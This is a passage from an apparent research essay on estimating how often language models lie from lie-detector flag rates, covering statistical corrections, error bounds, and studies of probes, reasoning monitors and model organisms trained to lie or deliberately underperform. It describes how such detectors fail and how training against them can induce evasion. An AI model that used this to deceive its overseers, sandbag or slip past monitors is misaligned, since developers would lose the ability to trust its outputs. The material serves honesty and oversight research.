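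The errors closely follow the bias formula. When classifiers trained on electronics reviews are tested on book reviews, the adjusted count is off by 28% to 30% of the true share of positive reviews. The formula gives this pattern if the classifiers miss a larger share of positive reviews on books than on electronics but mislabel the same share of negative ones. When classifiers trained on book reviews are tested on electronics reviews, the adjusted count is off by roughly a fifth of the share of negative reviews, as the formula predicts when the false positive rate rises. The averages don't show whether the adjusted counts are too high or too low, but the plain counts also fit this explanation.

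Another experiment is closer to a spectrum effect. Two-thirds of the positive reviews in the training data were about books. In the test samples, the researchers varied the share of positive reviews from 25% to 75% by adding or removing only positive book reviews. At 25%, all the positive reviews were about electronics, and the classifier recognised those less well. The adjusted methods were less accurate than when the mix of products among positive reviews stayed the same, and the researchers concluded that adjusting can do more harm than good in such cases.

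The plain count became more accurate, but only by luck. It normally overestimates the share of positive reviews when they are less common than in training. Here the classifier also missed more of them, which partly cancelled the overestimate.

The researchers also changed the meaning of "positive". For example, they might train a classifier to treat reviews with two or more stars as positive, then count only five-star reviews as positive in the test. Every method became less accurate as the two definitions differed more. A lie detector has the same problem if the people who labelled its validation set counted misleading but true statements as lies, but the analyst wants the rate of false statements only. The correction would then estimate the combined rate of false statements and misleading but true ones, and a better detector would not fix this.

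These experiments didn't include a class as rare as lying probably is in ordinary traffic. They also used a simple word-based classifier, so the size of the errors may not carry over to a modern lie detector, though the bias formula applies to any detector.

### Is the correction unbiased under distribution shift?

Lee and colleagues claim that, unlike other methods, the Rogan–Gladen estimate of a model's accuracy "remains unbiased under distribution shift". Their proof assumes that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity in both datasets, and that only the share of correct answers changes. Apart from a small bias from estimating the error rates on a limited number of labels, the claim is true for this kind of shift, called prior probability shift, but not for distribution shift in general.

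They tested it with the same simulated judge as before (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7). Half of the test answers were correct, while the share in the validation set varied from 25% to 75%. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed unbiased. One of the methods they compared it with, the difference estimator, starts with the share of test answers that the judge marks as correct. It then adds the share of validation answers that humans label correct, minus the share that the judge marks correct. Its formula gives an estimate 10 points too low when 25% of the validation answers are correct and 10 points too high when 75% are.

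This advantage can be large for lie detectors, because validation sets often contain a far higher share of lies than ordinary traffic does. Suppose half of the validation responses in the running example are lies. The detector flags 41% of all the validation responses, which is 9 points too low, so the difference estimator adds 9 points to the traffic's flag rate of 2.78%. The resulting estimate is that 11.8% of the traffic is lies, while the Rogan–Gladen correction gives the true rate of 1%.

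But if the judge's error rates change instead, the Rogan–Gladen correction has the larger error. Suppose the true accuracy is 50% in both datasets, and the judge's specificity is 0.7 on the validation set but 0.6 on the test answers. The difference estimator then gives 55%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction gives 58.3%. When both datasets have the same share of correct answers, the difference estimator's error is the numerator of the bias formula. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides this numerator by Se′ − F′, which makes the error larger.

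Lee and colleagues justify their assumption by pointing out that researchers normally use the same judge and prompt for both datasets. This isn't enough, because the same judge can make more mistakes on one set of answers than on another. Lee and colleagues accept this in their discussion of limitations, and mention the length and style of the answers and the type of prompt as possible causes.

### Fake hotel reviews

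Ott, Cardie and Hancock (2012), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities*, used the correction to estimate how many five-star reviews of Chicago hotels were fake on Expedia, Hotels.com, Orbitz, Priceline, TripAdvisor and Yelp. Their study is a useful comparison for language models because they also had to find trustworthy examples of both lies and honest statements.

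People are close to chance at recognising fake reviews, so the researchers could not rely on human labels to train the detector. They took their fake reviews from an earlier project, which had paid 400 online workers one dollar each to write a convincing five-star review of one of 20 popular Chicago hotels. As honest examples, they used 400 five-star reviews of the same hotels from the six sites. They assumed that these were truthful because hotels that already have many reviews should have a smaller share of fakes.

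They trained a classifier that uses single words and pairs of words. In the earlier project, a similar classifier correctly labelled about 90% of a balanced set of reviews.

To measure the sensitivity, the researchers held out one hotel at a time, trained the classifier on the other 19, and counted how many of the held-out hotel's fake reviews it caught. This tests the classifier on hotels it hasn't seen, but all the fakes came from paid workers. The researchers acknowledge that fakes from other sources may be different, and those written by a hotel owner or a professional reviewer might be harder to catch.

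Specificity was harder to estimate because the honest training reviews all came from 20 popular hotels, so they didn't represent Chicago hotel reviews in general. The researchers therefore drew 400 unlabelled reviews at random from each site, treated them all as truthful, and counted every flag as a false positive.

They then calculated two estimates for each site over time. The first, which they called the naive estimate, is the Rogan–Gladen correction, and it was often negative. The second came from a Bayesian model like those used for antibody surveys, and it was that about 2% of reviews on Hotels.com and 6% on TripAdvisor were fake. The TripAdvisor estimate fell to about 5% when the researchers excluded reviews by first-time reviewers, and to about 4% when they also excluded those by second-time reviewers.

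The researchers had expected more deception on sites where it is easy to post a fake review. The estimated rate of deception was rising on TripAdvisor and Yelp, which let anyone review a hotel, and flat or falling on the four sites that required a booking. The researchers could not check these estimates because nobody knew the true rates, so they relied more on the differences between sites than on the exact figures.

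### Lies in the honest set

Because the 400 reviews are a random sample, they contain fakes at about the same rate as the rest of the site. The classifier should therefore flag about the same share of each. The naive estimate uses the share flagged in the sample as F′ and the share flagged in the rest as q, so q − F′ is zero apart from chance. The estimate will be close to zero whether 2% or 30% of the site's reviews are fake.

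The general formula is simple. Suppose a share c of the supposedly honest set are really lies, and the detector catches them as often as other lies. The measured false positive rate is then F + c × (Se − F). If everything else is correct, the Rogan–Gladen estimate becomes

(π − c) / (1 − c)

Lies in the honest set lower the estimate almost one for one. If the true rate is 1%, the estimate falls to 0.9% when 0.1% of the honest set is lies, and to zero when 1% is. A better detector doesn't reduce this error, because the detector's error rates cancel out of the calculation.

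Using a random sample from the target population as the honest set removes the whole deception rate from the naive estimate, however low that rate is. Chance then makes the estimate negative about half of the time. Ott and colleagues suggested that their honest sets might contain fakes, which could explain their negative estimates, but they describe this as a problem when deception is common.

The Bayesian model avoids negative values but can't recover the missing information. Suppose the classifier flags 10% of the 400 reviews and 10% of the other reviews, and it catches 90% of fakes. With the uniform prior that Ott and colleagues used for the rate of deception, the model's average estimate would be about 1.3%. If both flag rates were 20%, the estimate would be about 2.1%. The estimate of 2% for Hotels.com may therefore come mostly from the prior and the uncertainty about the specificity.

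The trends are more informative than the levels, because the same false positive rate is subtracted at every date. Suppose fakes on a site rose steadily from 0% to 12% of reviews and made up an average of 6% of the honest set. The naive estimates would rise from about −6% to 6%, so they would be wrong at every date but show the increase fairly well. TripAdvisor's 6% might have arisen this way. A trend could also appear because honest reviewers changed how they write, which would change the false positive rate. Levels are harder to compare across sites, because each site had its own honest set, and the subtraction removes that site's average rate of fakes.

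Estimating how often a language model lies involves the same choice between two sources of honest responses. Ordinary conversations are representative of real traffic but may contain unnoticed lies. Responses to simple questions the model clearly knows the answers to are easier to verify, but the detector may flag them less often than it flags honest responses in real traffic. If the true lying rate is 1%, the honest set can contain at most about one lie per 1,000 responses to keep the error from unnoticed lies below a tenth of that rate.

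### Correcting each kind of response separately

When the mix of responses has changed, the analyst can measure the error rates separately for each kind of response. Lee and colleagues suggest dividing the responses into groups, or strata, such as short and long ones. The analyst corrects the flag rate within each stratum and then averages the results, weighting each stratum by its share of the traffic.

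In the earlier example, the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of honest factual answers and 8% of honest fiction. Suppose fiction makes up 30% of the traffic, and 1% of each kind are lies. The detector then flags about 1.3% of the factual answers and 8.7% of the fiction. If the analyst corrects each stratum with the right error rates, both estimates are 1%, and so is their average. With a single false positive rate of 2% for all the traffic, the estimate was 1.95%.

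This works only if the analyst can sort the traffic without knowing which responses are lies. Requests for fiction are fairly easy to recognise, but hard lies look like honest responses, which is why the detector misses them. The error rates can also change within a stratum. An analyst who separates fiction from factual answers will still get the wrong lying rate if the fiction in the traffic is more likely to trigger false flags than the fiction in the validation set.

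Each stratum also needs its own labels. If an analyst divides 1,000 honest validation responses equally among 20 strata, each stratum gets only 50. With a false positive rate of 2%, more than a third of the strata would have no false flags. Some of the corrected rates would probably be negative, and the analyst should leave them negative when averaging.

A regression model can share information between strata. *Skewed Score*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, proposes a Bayesian regression in which a score depends on who graded the response, how long it is and which language model wrote it. The analyst then doesn't have to estimate every combination of length and language model separately. But the regression still has to include the features that affect the grader's mistakes, and it can't correct for a feature nobody recorded.

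### Bounds on the rate of lying

If the analyst doesn't know the detector's error rates on the traffic but can give a believable range for each, they can calculate the range of possible lying rates. Economists call this partial identification. Manski and Molinari (2020) used it early in the pandemic in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*. They argued that it was misguided to report a single estimate based on assumptions nobody could justify.

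Manski and Molinari assumed that every positive result was correct, that 10% to 40% of people who tested negative had been infected, and that infection was no more common among untested people than among tested ones. Under these assumptions, the infection rate by 6 April 2020 was between 0.8% and 64.5% in New York and between 0.3% and 51.0% in Italy. The ranges were wide mainly because about 98% or 99% of the population had not been tested.

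Such wide bounds can still rule out some estimates. In Italy, 12.5% of people with confirmed infections had died, but the bounds put the death rate among all infected people between 0.1% and 8.6%. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) derived narrower bounds by assuming limits on the test's errors and on how strongly testing targeted infected people. By the middle of April, these bounds put the death rate among infected people in Italy well above that of influenza.

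A developer who runs a lie detector on all of a model's traffic tests every response, so the uncertainty comes only from the detector. False flags can outnumber the lies the detector catches, so the developer can't assume that every flag is correct and needs ranges for both of the detector's error rates.

The corrected rate falls as either the sensitivity (Se) or the false positive rate (F) rises, provided the detector does better than chance and the flag rate lies between F and Se. The highest possible rate of lying therefore comes from the lowest plausible values of both. The lowest possible rate comes from the highest plausible values of both, or is zero if the highest plausible false positive rate is at least as large as the flag rate.

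Suppose the flag rate is 2.78%, as in the running example, the sensitivity is between 0.6 and 0.9, and the false positive rate is between 1% and 3%. The upper bound on the lying rate is (0.0278 − 0.01) / (0.6 − 0.01), or 3.0%. The lower bound is zero, because a false positive rate of 2.78% would account for all the flags. The next table shows how the bounds depend on the two ranges.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Possible rate of lying |
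|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.8 | 2% | 1.0% |
| 0.6–0.9 | 2% | 0.9–1.3% |
| 0.8 | 1–3% | 0–2.3% |
| 0.6–0.9 | 1.5–2.5% | 0.3–2.2% |
| 0.6–0.9 | 1–3% | 0–3.0% |
| 0.3–0.9 | 1–3% | 0–6.1% |

Uncertainty about the false positive rate has the larger effect unless the detector might be missing most of the lies. These bounds treat the flag rate as exactly known. With 100,000 responses, allowing for sampling error in the flag rate raises the upper bound from 3.0% to about 3.2%. More responses would remove this extra uncertainty but leave the rest of the range unchanged.

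The analyst can calculate an upper bound on the lie rate without knowing the false positive rate. If the detector catches at least 60% of lies, no more than 0.0278 / 0.6, or 4.6%, of responses can be lies, because false flags would only lower this figure. Without a minimum sensitivity, the analyst has no useful upper bound, since the detector might be missing almost every lie.

Unlike a hierarchical model, bounds don't treat some values within the assumed range as more likely than others. But they still depend on the range the analyst chooses. If the analyst assumes the false positive rate is at least 1% and it is actually 0.5%, the true rate of lying could be above the upper bound.

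A strict cut-off can make the bounds much more useful. The strict detector from the earlier sections catches half of all lies and wrongly flags one honest response in 1,000, so it flags about 0.6% of responses when 1% are lies. Suppose the analyst knows only that its sensitivity is between 0.3 and 0.7 and its false positive rate is between 0.05% and 0.2%. The rate of lying is then between 0.6% and 1.8%. The analyst can still conclude that the model sometimes lies, even though the false positive rate could vary by a factor of four.

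## How much do the error rates of lie detectors for language models vary?

An analyst has to assume a range for the detector's error rates to put bounds on the rate of lying, and published tests are the obvious source. In these tests, the same detector can be nearly perfect on one model and close to useless on another. Most of the tests also use lies that researchers instructed or trained a model to tell, so they are weak evidence of a detector's error rates on lies that deployed models tell unprompted.

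### The same detectors on 32 models

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors on 32 open-weight models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. They asked each model trivia questions in neutral wording and kept only the questions it answered correctly, taking a correct answer as evidence that the model believed it. They then asked those questions again under 128 different system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. Half of the prompts encouraged honesty, and the other half induced lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction.

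One of the detectors is a monitor, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt. The researchers trained the other three separately for each model:

- The Apollo probe averages a score over all the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a response. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced it in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025).
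- The did-you-lie probe asks the model whether it just lied and reads its activations at the yes or no.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the response, and looks at how strongly the model leans towards each answer.

The table shows the detectors' balanced accuracy, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Guessing would give 0.50. The last column gives the median for models that the researchers trained to lie.

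| Detector | Prompted lies, lowest model | Median model | Highest model | Trained lies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reasoning monitor | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.50 |

The monitor scored 0.60 or less on four models, including Llama 3.3 70B. None of the four writes out its reasoning before answering, so the monitor probably had little evidence of whether a wrong answer was a lie or a mistake.

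Doubling the balanced accuracy and subtracting one gives Se − F, the denominator of the Rogan–Gladen correction. For the Apollo probe, this difference ranges from 0.28 to 0.90, so an extra percentage point of lying would raise the flag rate by 0.28 points on one model and by 0.90 points on another.

Detectors with the same balanced accuracy can have different false positive rates. A balanced accuracy of 0.95 could mean that the detector catches 90% of lies and never flags an honest response, or that it catches every lie and flags 10% of honest responses. When lying is rare, the first detector would flag almost no responses, while the second would flag about 10% of them.

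All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. But a model's capability is a poor predictor of how well a particular detector will do on it. On Gemma 4 31B, for example, the Apollo probe scored 0.95 and the did-you-lie probe only 0.68.

A detector's error rates can differ even between successive versions of a model. The Apollo probe scored 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on Qwen 3.6 27B. Suppose both versions lie in 2% of their responses, and the probe wrongly flags 1% of honest responses from each. An analyst who kept using the old version's error rates would estimate a lying rate of 1.5% for the new one, so lying would seem to have fallen by a quarter.

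The probe's scores also depend on its training data. When Cooney and colleagues trained the Apollo probe on more varied examples, its median score hardly changed, but its score fell from 0.95 to 0.82 on the older Qwen model and rose from 0.84 to 0.92 on the newer one.

### A 1% threshold that counted tokens

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a false positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code.

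The probe scores a response by averaging the scores of the response's tokens. To get a false positive rate of 1%, the researchers should have chosen the cut-off that 1% of ordinary responses exceed. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the responses and chose the cut-off that 1% of the tokens exceed. When Cooney and colleagues corrected this, the probe's sensitivity on a set of role-play lies fell from 96% to 73.2%.

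The two cut-offs can differ a lot because long responses contribute more tokens. Suppose 95 of 100 honest responses have 200 tokens each, and the other five have 20 tokens each and score highly throughout. The short responses contain only 0.5% of the tokens, so a cut-off that 1% of tokens exceed can flag all five. The false positive rate would then be 5% of responses.

The correction lowered the probe's sensitivity, so it must have raised the cut-off. The original cut-off therefore flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

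Correcting a flag rate with the published figures can make the estimated lying rate too high or too low. Suppose 1% of responses are lies and the original cut-off has a false positive rate of 3%. An analyst who uses that cut-off but assumes a false positive rate of 1% would estimate a lying rate of 3.1%. An analyst who sets the cut-off properly but still assumes a sensitivity of 96% would estimate 0.76%.

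The 1% rate also applies only to the responses used to set the cut-off, which were answers to everyday instructions. The probe might flag honest fiction or honest answers under pressure much more often.

### Lies that come from training

Researchers often test detectors on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing organisms and found limited evidence that the models believed something different from what they said, so they trained 13 of their own from the two Qwen models. One kind assumes that the user is a woman and uses that assumption in its reasoning, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. Another deliberately makes mistakes on maths questions asked in English.

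They kept only training examples in which the written reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. Because a model could learn to write such reasoning without holding the belief, they also tested some organisms on unfamiliar tasks. For example, they asked for French translations in which the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the intended belief in 60% of these cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions.

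On these trained lies, the Apollo probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.52, even though the researchers had trained a new probe for each organism. But its AUROC, the chance that a random lie scores higher than a random honest response, was 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing. With an AUROC of 0.75, some cut-off must have a balanced accuracy of about 0.65 or higher. The cut-off set on ordinary responses was therefore in the wrong place, and an analyst couldn't know this without labelled lies from the same model.

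To find out why the detectors failed, Cooney and colleagues gave a Qwen model the gender belief through a system prompt instead of through training. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did no better than chance, so the kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the prompted model, which suggests that training caused it to fail on the organisms.

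The reasoning monitor did best on the trained lies, but Cooney and colleagues warn that this is partly because they selected model organisms that reveal their beliefs in their reasoning. The result doesn't show how many lies the monitor would catch if the model never mentioned them in its reasoning.

### One detector on several kinds of lie

Kretschmar and colleagues built *Liars' Bench* (2025) to test detectors on prompted and trained lies. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-type probes and the unrelated-questions method performed close to chance in many of its settings.

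Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested transfer between kinds of lie more directly. They collected about 200,000 labelled responses in 12 settings, including false factual claims, feigned inability, agreement with a user's mistake, and false explanations of how a model reached its answer. They trained Gemma 3 models to recognise half the kinds of lie and tested them on the other half. Training raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data, but the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75 on the others.

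Detectors worked better on a new kind of lie when it looked similar to the lies they were trained on. Detectors trained on cases where a model falsely denied being able to read pictures made of text also worked on a model that played chess badly on purpose. But detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught models pretending to be unable to do something in this way.

In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested lie detection in five settings, three of them with Claude models trained to lie or hide something. When they asked each model to classify its own statements, the average AUROC was 0.82. Their best method first trained the model on unrelated data to be more honest, and reached 0.88.

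The correction needs a sensitivity and a false positive rate at a particular cut-off, and AUROC gives neither. The last column of the next table gives a rough estimate of the sensitivity, assuming that the scores of lies and of honest responses follow bell curves of equal width. Real scores may not follow such curves, so the percentages are only illustrations.

| Detector and lies | AUROC | Implied sensitivity at a 1% false positive rate |
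|---|---:|---:|
| Trained Gemma 3, familiar kinds of lie | 0.95 | 50% |
| Trained Gemma 3, unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 | 6–8% |
| Prompted Qwen3-235B | 0.98–0.99 | 72–83% |
| Claude models classifying their own statements | 0.82 | 15% |
| The same after honesty training | 0.88 | 25% |
| Apollo probe on trained lies | 0.75 | 8% |

A drop in AUROC from 0.95 to 0.75 could mean that a strict detector catches one lie in twelve instead of one in two. An analyst who corrected using the detection rate for the wrong kind of lie could then underestimate the rate of lying by a factor of six or more.

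For the Qwen3-235B figure, Hopkins and colleagues simply asked that large model whether a response was a lie. Models prompted this way often beat the specially trained detectors on unfamiliar lies. Models were also better at judging a transcript presented as another AI's than at saying whether they themselves had lied.

Asking a model about itself can produce many false confessions. Wang and colleagues trained a Claude model to do badly at maths unless the prompt contained a password, then had it continue the conversation. The model said its solution was wrong in 77% of cases where it was wrong, but also in 40% of cases where it was correct.

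Cooney and colleagues asked models 160 questions each about four hidden behaviours that none of the models had. Llama 3.3 70B falsely confessed 31 times (19%), Qwen 3.6 27B four times and Qwen 3.5 27B once. These aren't quite false positive rates for lie detection, because the questions were about hidden behaviours rather than whether the last response was a lie. Still, they show that the same method of questioning can produce almost no false alarms on one model and too many to be usable on another.

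### Choosing a sensitivity in advance

A developer can try to control the sensitivity by lowering the cut-off until the detector catches a chosen share of the lies in a validation set. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) did this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, with probes on models of up to 405 billion parameters. Their method uses a probe to select responses for expensive, reliable reviewers to check. Cheaper reviewers, who can be fooled by a plausible lie, judge the rest, and the developer trains the model on both sets of judgements.

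With a cut-off that caught 99% of validation lies, the share of the trained models' responses that were undetected lies fell from 34% for the smallest model to 14% for the largest. The decline is encouraging, but the detector's sensitivity didn't stay at 99%. Even if every response from the largest model were a lie, the detector would have missed 14% of them, so its sensitivity was at most 86%. For the smallest model, the limit is 66%. These limits are approximate because the deception labels came from GPT-4o.

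Cundy and Gleave found in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) that training a model against a detector can change the detector's sensitivity.

Fixing the sensitivity also allows the false positive rate to rise. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues found that the false positive rate could become impractically high when they trained the probe on a different dataset from the one used to train the model. For instance, they tested probes trained on simple true and false statements on conversations in which a model was hiding facts given in its instructions.

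### Uncertain labels

Measuring a detector's sensitivity requires confirmed lies, which are hard to get. Hopkins and colleagues first labelled responses automatically, for example by checking whether a model changed its answer to agree with the user. But any change to a prompt can randomly change a model's answer, sometimes towards the user's view. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed.

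The revised labels aren't certain either. GPT-5 agreed with a human annotator on all ten examples of a model going along with a user's mistake, seven of ten false explanations and six of ten game-playing cases. With so few examples, seven out of ten is compatible with a true agreement rate from 35% to 93%.

Sincere errors mislabelled as lies lower a detector's measured sensitivity. Suppose a quarter of the responses labelled as lies in the running example's validation set are sincere errors, and the detector flags them as rarely as other honest responses. Its measured sensitivity would be about 0.61 instead of 0.80, and the estimated lying rate would be 1.3% instead of 1%. This kind of mislabelling matters less than lies mislabelled as honest responses.

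Cooney and colleagues found another source of doubt in a *Liars' Bench* setting where models give wrong answers to questions about dangerous topics. A checking model disagreed with the official answer for 34% of the responses labelled as lies. If the official answer is wrong, the question may be hard and the model may have been guessing both times, although the error alone doesn't establish whether the model lied.

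The labels are most reliable for the lies that are easiest to produce. Researchers can tell a model to lie about a capital city and be fairly sure that it knows the right answer. A deployed model might instead exaggerate how thoroughly it tested some code, without being asked to. EleutherAI, a research group, noted after a lie-detection contest that the lies models are instructed or trained to tell are often factual claims that a judge can check without understanding the model's goals. Lies about how to weigh evidence may be much harder to catch, especially for a judge weaker than the model it judges.

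A few researchers have looked for lies that were not created for an experiment. Casademunt and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3 models, whose developer trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. The models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information. Asking the censored models to classify their own answers worked nearly as well as asking an uncensored model. These results are better evidence about deployed models than results from instructed lies, though the test covered only 90 questions and the falsehoods all came from one kind of training.

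### Can anyone label a model's lies?

Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have the examples they need to evaluate a deception detector. One of their three reasons is that a model may say something false as a reflex. For example, a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice may have learned only to respond to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything. To distinguish such a reflex from deception, researchers would have to vary the situation and see whether the model's behaviour depends on what the user is likely to believe.

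The model may also be role-playing. In one MASK example, it is cast as a secret service agent who must tell the president whether a facility is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its posture and expression, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real applications. They acknowledge that the question may have made the model more suspicious.

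The third difficulty is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the MASK personas. The researchers conclude that Gemini may have sincerely accepted that it was Qwen, in which case a detector that flagged the claim as a lie would be wrong.

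Smith and colleagues think that versions of all three problems remain even if researchers count knowing falsehoods instead of strategic deception. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger may know that the answer is false, or it may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. They also doubt that written reasoning can provide all the labels. If researchers label a response as a lie only when the model's reasoning mentions lying, they can't tell whether their detector would catch lies that the reasoning doesn't mention.

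One of the researchers behind Wang and colleagues' study replied to Smith and colleagues on the forum LessWrong. The researcher agreed that the difficulties were real and had slowed progress, but defended the focus on knowing falsehoods, arguing that it is possible to measure whether a model believes many factual statements. This seems right for trivia questions, which can be asked in many ways. It is less convincing for statements about a model's own goals or reasoning, where the model may not have a stable belief to measure.

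Another commenter questioned the distinction between lying and role-play. People have a real character to return to when they stop acting, but a language model's usual helpful persona may be only the most likely of many. If so, saying that the model "was only playing a part" may not describe anything definite about it, which would make labels in role-play settings even less certain than Smith and colleagues suggest. An analyst estimating a rate can still leave out anything that users would recognise as fiction, provided they apply the same rule to the validation set and the traffic.

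Cooney and colleagues add that verifying a belief is itself a kind of lie detection. Researchers can validate a detector only on lies they have already caught another way, and these may be easier to detect than the rest. Suppose half of the lies in the traffic are verifiable, and a detector catches 90% of those but only 30% of the others. Its true sensitivity is 60%, so a correction based on 90% would underestimate the rate of lying by about a third.

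### What one flag rate allows

Suppose an analyst runs the Apollo probe on a new model and the probe flags 2.78% of responses. The next table shows the estimated rate of lying at the balanced accuracies that Cooney and colleagues measured. The researchers set the cut-off to flag 1% of ordinary responses, so the column for a 1% false positive rate is the natural starting point. The other two columns show how much a small change in that rate would affect the estimate.

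| Evidence used | Balanced accuracy | Se − F | Estimate if F is 0.5% | Estimate if F is 1% | Estimate if F is 2% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Prompted lies, highest model | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.9% |
| Prompted lies, median model | 0.84 | 0.68 | 3.4% | 2.6% | 1.1% |
| Prompted lies, lowest model | 0.64 | 0.28 | 8.1% | 6.4% | 2.8% |
| Trained lies, median | 0.52 | 0.04 | 57.0% | 44.5% | 19.5% |

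Even if the false positive rate is exactly 1%, the same flag rate could mean that the model lies in 2% of its responses or in 44.5% of them, depending on the detector's sensitivity. Uncertainty about sensitivity hardly matters when lying is rare, as discussed earlier, but these measurements of sensitivity vary so much that the analyst can't assume lying is rare.

The true rate of lying could also be zero. A false positive rate of 2.78% would explain every flag, and even a detector with a balanced accuracy of 0.95 can have a false positive rate of up to 10%. A detector that flags 1% of answers to everyday instructions won't necessarily have a similar false positive rate on a deployed model's traffic.

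The best score in the comparison was the reasoning monitor's 0.99 on Kimi K2.5. Even if that score is exact, the monitor's false positive rate could be anywhere from 0% to 2%, so a flag rate of 2.78% would mean that between 0.8% and 2.8% of responses are lies. To narrow this range, an analyst would need to measure the false positive rate separately, on honest responses like those in the traffic.

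## Can labelling a sample of the deployed traffic give a better estimate?

An analyst who labels responses from the target traffic can count the lies directly, without assuming that the detector has the same error rates there as on a benchmark. The detector is still useful, mainly for choosing which responses to label. However, the estimate can only be as accurate as the labels, and it is hard to establish that a model lied.

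### Labelling a random sample

In the simplest design, the analyst draws responses at random from the traffic, labels them, and reports the share that are lies. With m labels, the half-width of the 95% confidence interval is about

1.96 × √(π(1 − π) / m)

In the running example, where 1% of responses are lies, a sample of 2,500 would contain about 25 lies, and the half-width would be 0.39 percentage points. Reducing it to 0.2 points takes about 9,500 labels. For the same half-width, the Rogan–Gladen correction needed about 35,000 labelled honest responses from outside the deployed traffic, even with unlimited traffic.

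The sample has to be random, because conversations that users reported, or that engineers happened to open, probably contain lies more often than the rest. If privacy rules exclude some users' conversations, the estimate applies only to the remaining users.

The formula for the half-width fails when the sample contains no lies, because it gives a width of zero. A model that lies at a rate π produces no lies in m responses with probability (1 − π)^m. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 responses, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, and it is lower for higher rates. An analyst who finds no lies in 3,000 responses can therefore give 0.1% as an upper limit with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the limit is close to 3/m. Finding one lie in 3,000 raises the limit to about 0.16%, and finding two raises it to 0.21%.

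A clean sample doesn't show that the model never lies. A model that lies in 0.05% of its responses would pass this test 22% of the time, but would tell 5,000 lies in ten million responses. Lowering the limit to 0.01% takes 30,000 labelled responses with no lies among them.

### Labelling flagged and unflagged responses separately

A random sample of 2,500 responses contains only about 70 that the detector flags, although most of the lies are among them. The analyst can instead draw one sample from the flagged responses and another from the unflagged ones, then weight each result by that group's share of the traffic:

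π = q × (share of lies among flagged) + (1 − q) × (share of lies among unflagged)

If the analyst labels 500 flagged and 2,000 unflagged responses in the running example, they should expect to find about 144 lies in the flagged sample and about four in the unflagged one. Weighting each sample's lie rate by its group's share of traffic gives an estimate of 0.0278 × 144/500 + 0.9722 × 4/2,000, or about 1%. The 95% confidence interval has a half-width of about 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.39 for 2,500 random labels. A simple random sample would need about 7,700 labels to be as precise.

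Three-quarters of the remaining variance comes from the unflagged sample. If the traffic consists of 100,000 responses, each lie in the unflagged sample represents about 49 lies in the traffic, while each lie in the flagged sample represents fewer than six. Finding eight lies in the unflagged sample instead of four would raise the estimate to 1.2%.

With so few lies, the 0.22 points also understate the uncertainty on the upper side. An exact 95% interval for a count of four runs from 1.1 to 10.2, so the unflagged lies could make up anywhere from 0.05% to 0.50% of the traffic. An analyst should use an interval designed for small counts, especially if the unflagged sample contains no lies. By the rule of three, unflagged lies could then still make up to about 0.15% of the traffic.

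Changing how the 2,500 labels are split between the flagged and unflagged groups hardly helps. The best split, 556 flagged and 1,944 unflagged, leaves the half-width at 0.22 points. An equal split gives 0.25.

The best cut-off for this design can differ from the best one for the Rogan–Gladen correction. The strict detector from the earlier sections was better for the correction because it produced so few false flags. Here it leaves half the lies unflagged, and finding them takes many labels. The half-width is 0.28 points even with the best split. An analyst with access to the scores can also use more than two groups. With the three-bin detector described earlier and a lying rate of 1%, sampling each bin separately gives a half-width of 0.24 points, compared with 0.28 or 0.29 for a single cut-off.

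Labelling only the flagged responses gives a lower bound on the rate of lying. It measures the detector's precision, here about 29%, and shows that the lies the detector caught make up about 0.8% of the traffic. If the detector catches 80% of lies, the true rate is 1%, but if it catches only 10%, the true rate is 8%. To get an upper bound, the analyst also has to label some unflagged responses.

Sampling from the traffic also protects the estimate when the detector gets worse. Suppose its false positive rate doubles to 4%. The flag rate rises to 4.76%, and a Rogan–Gladen correction with the old error rates gives 3.5%. The estimate from separate samples is still 1% on average, and its half-width grows only from 0.22 to 0.25 points.

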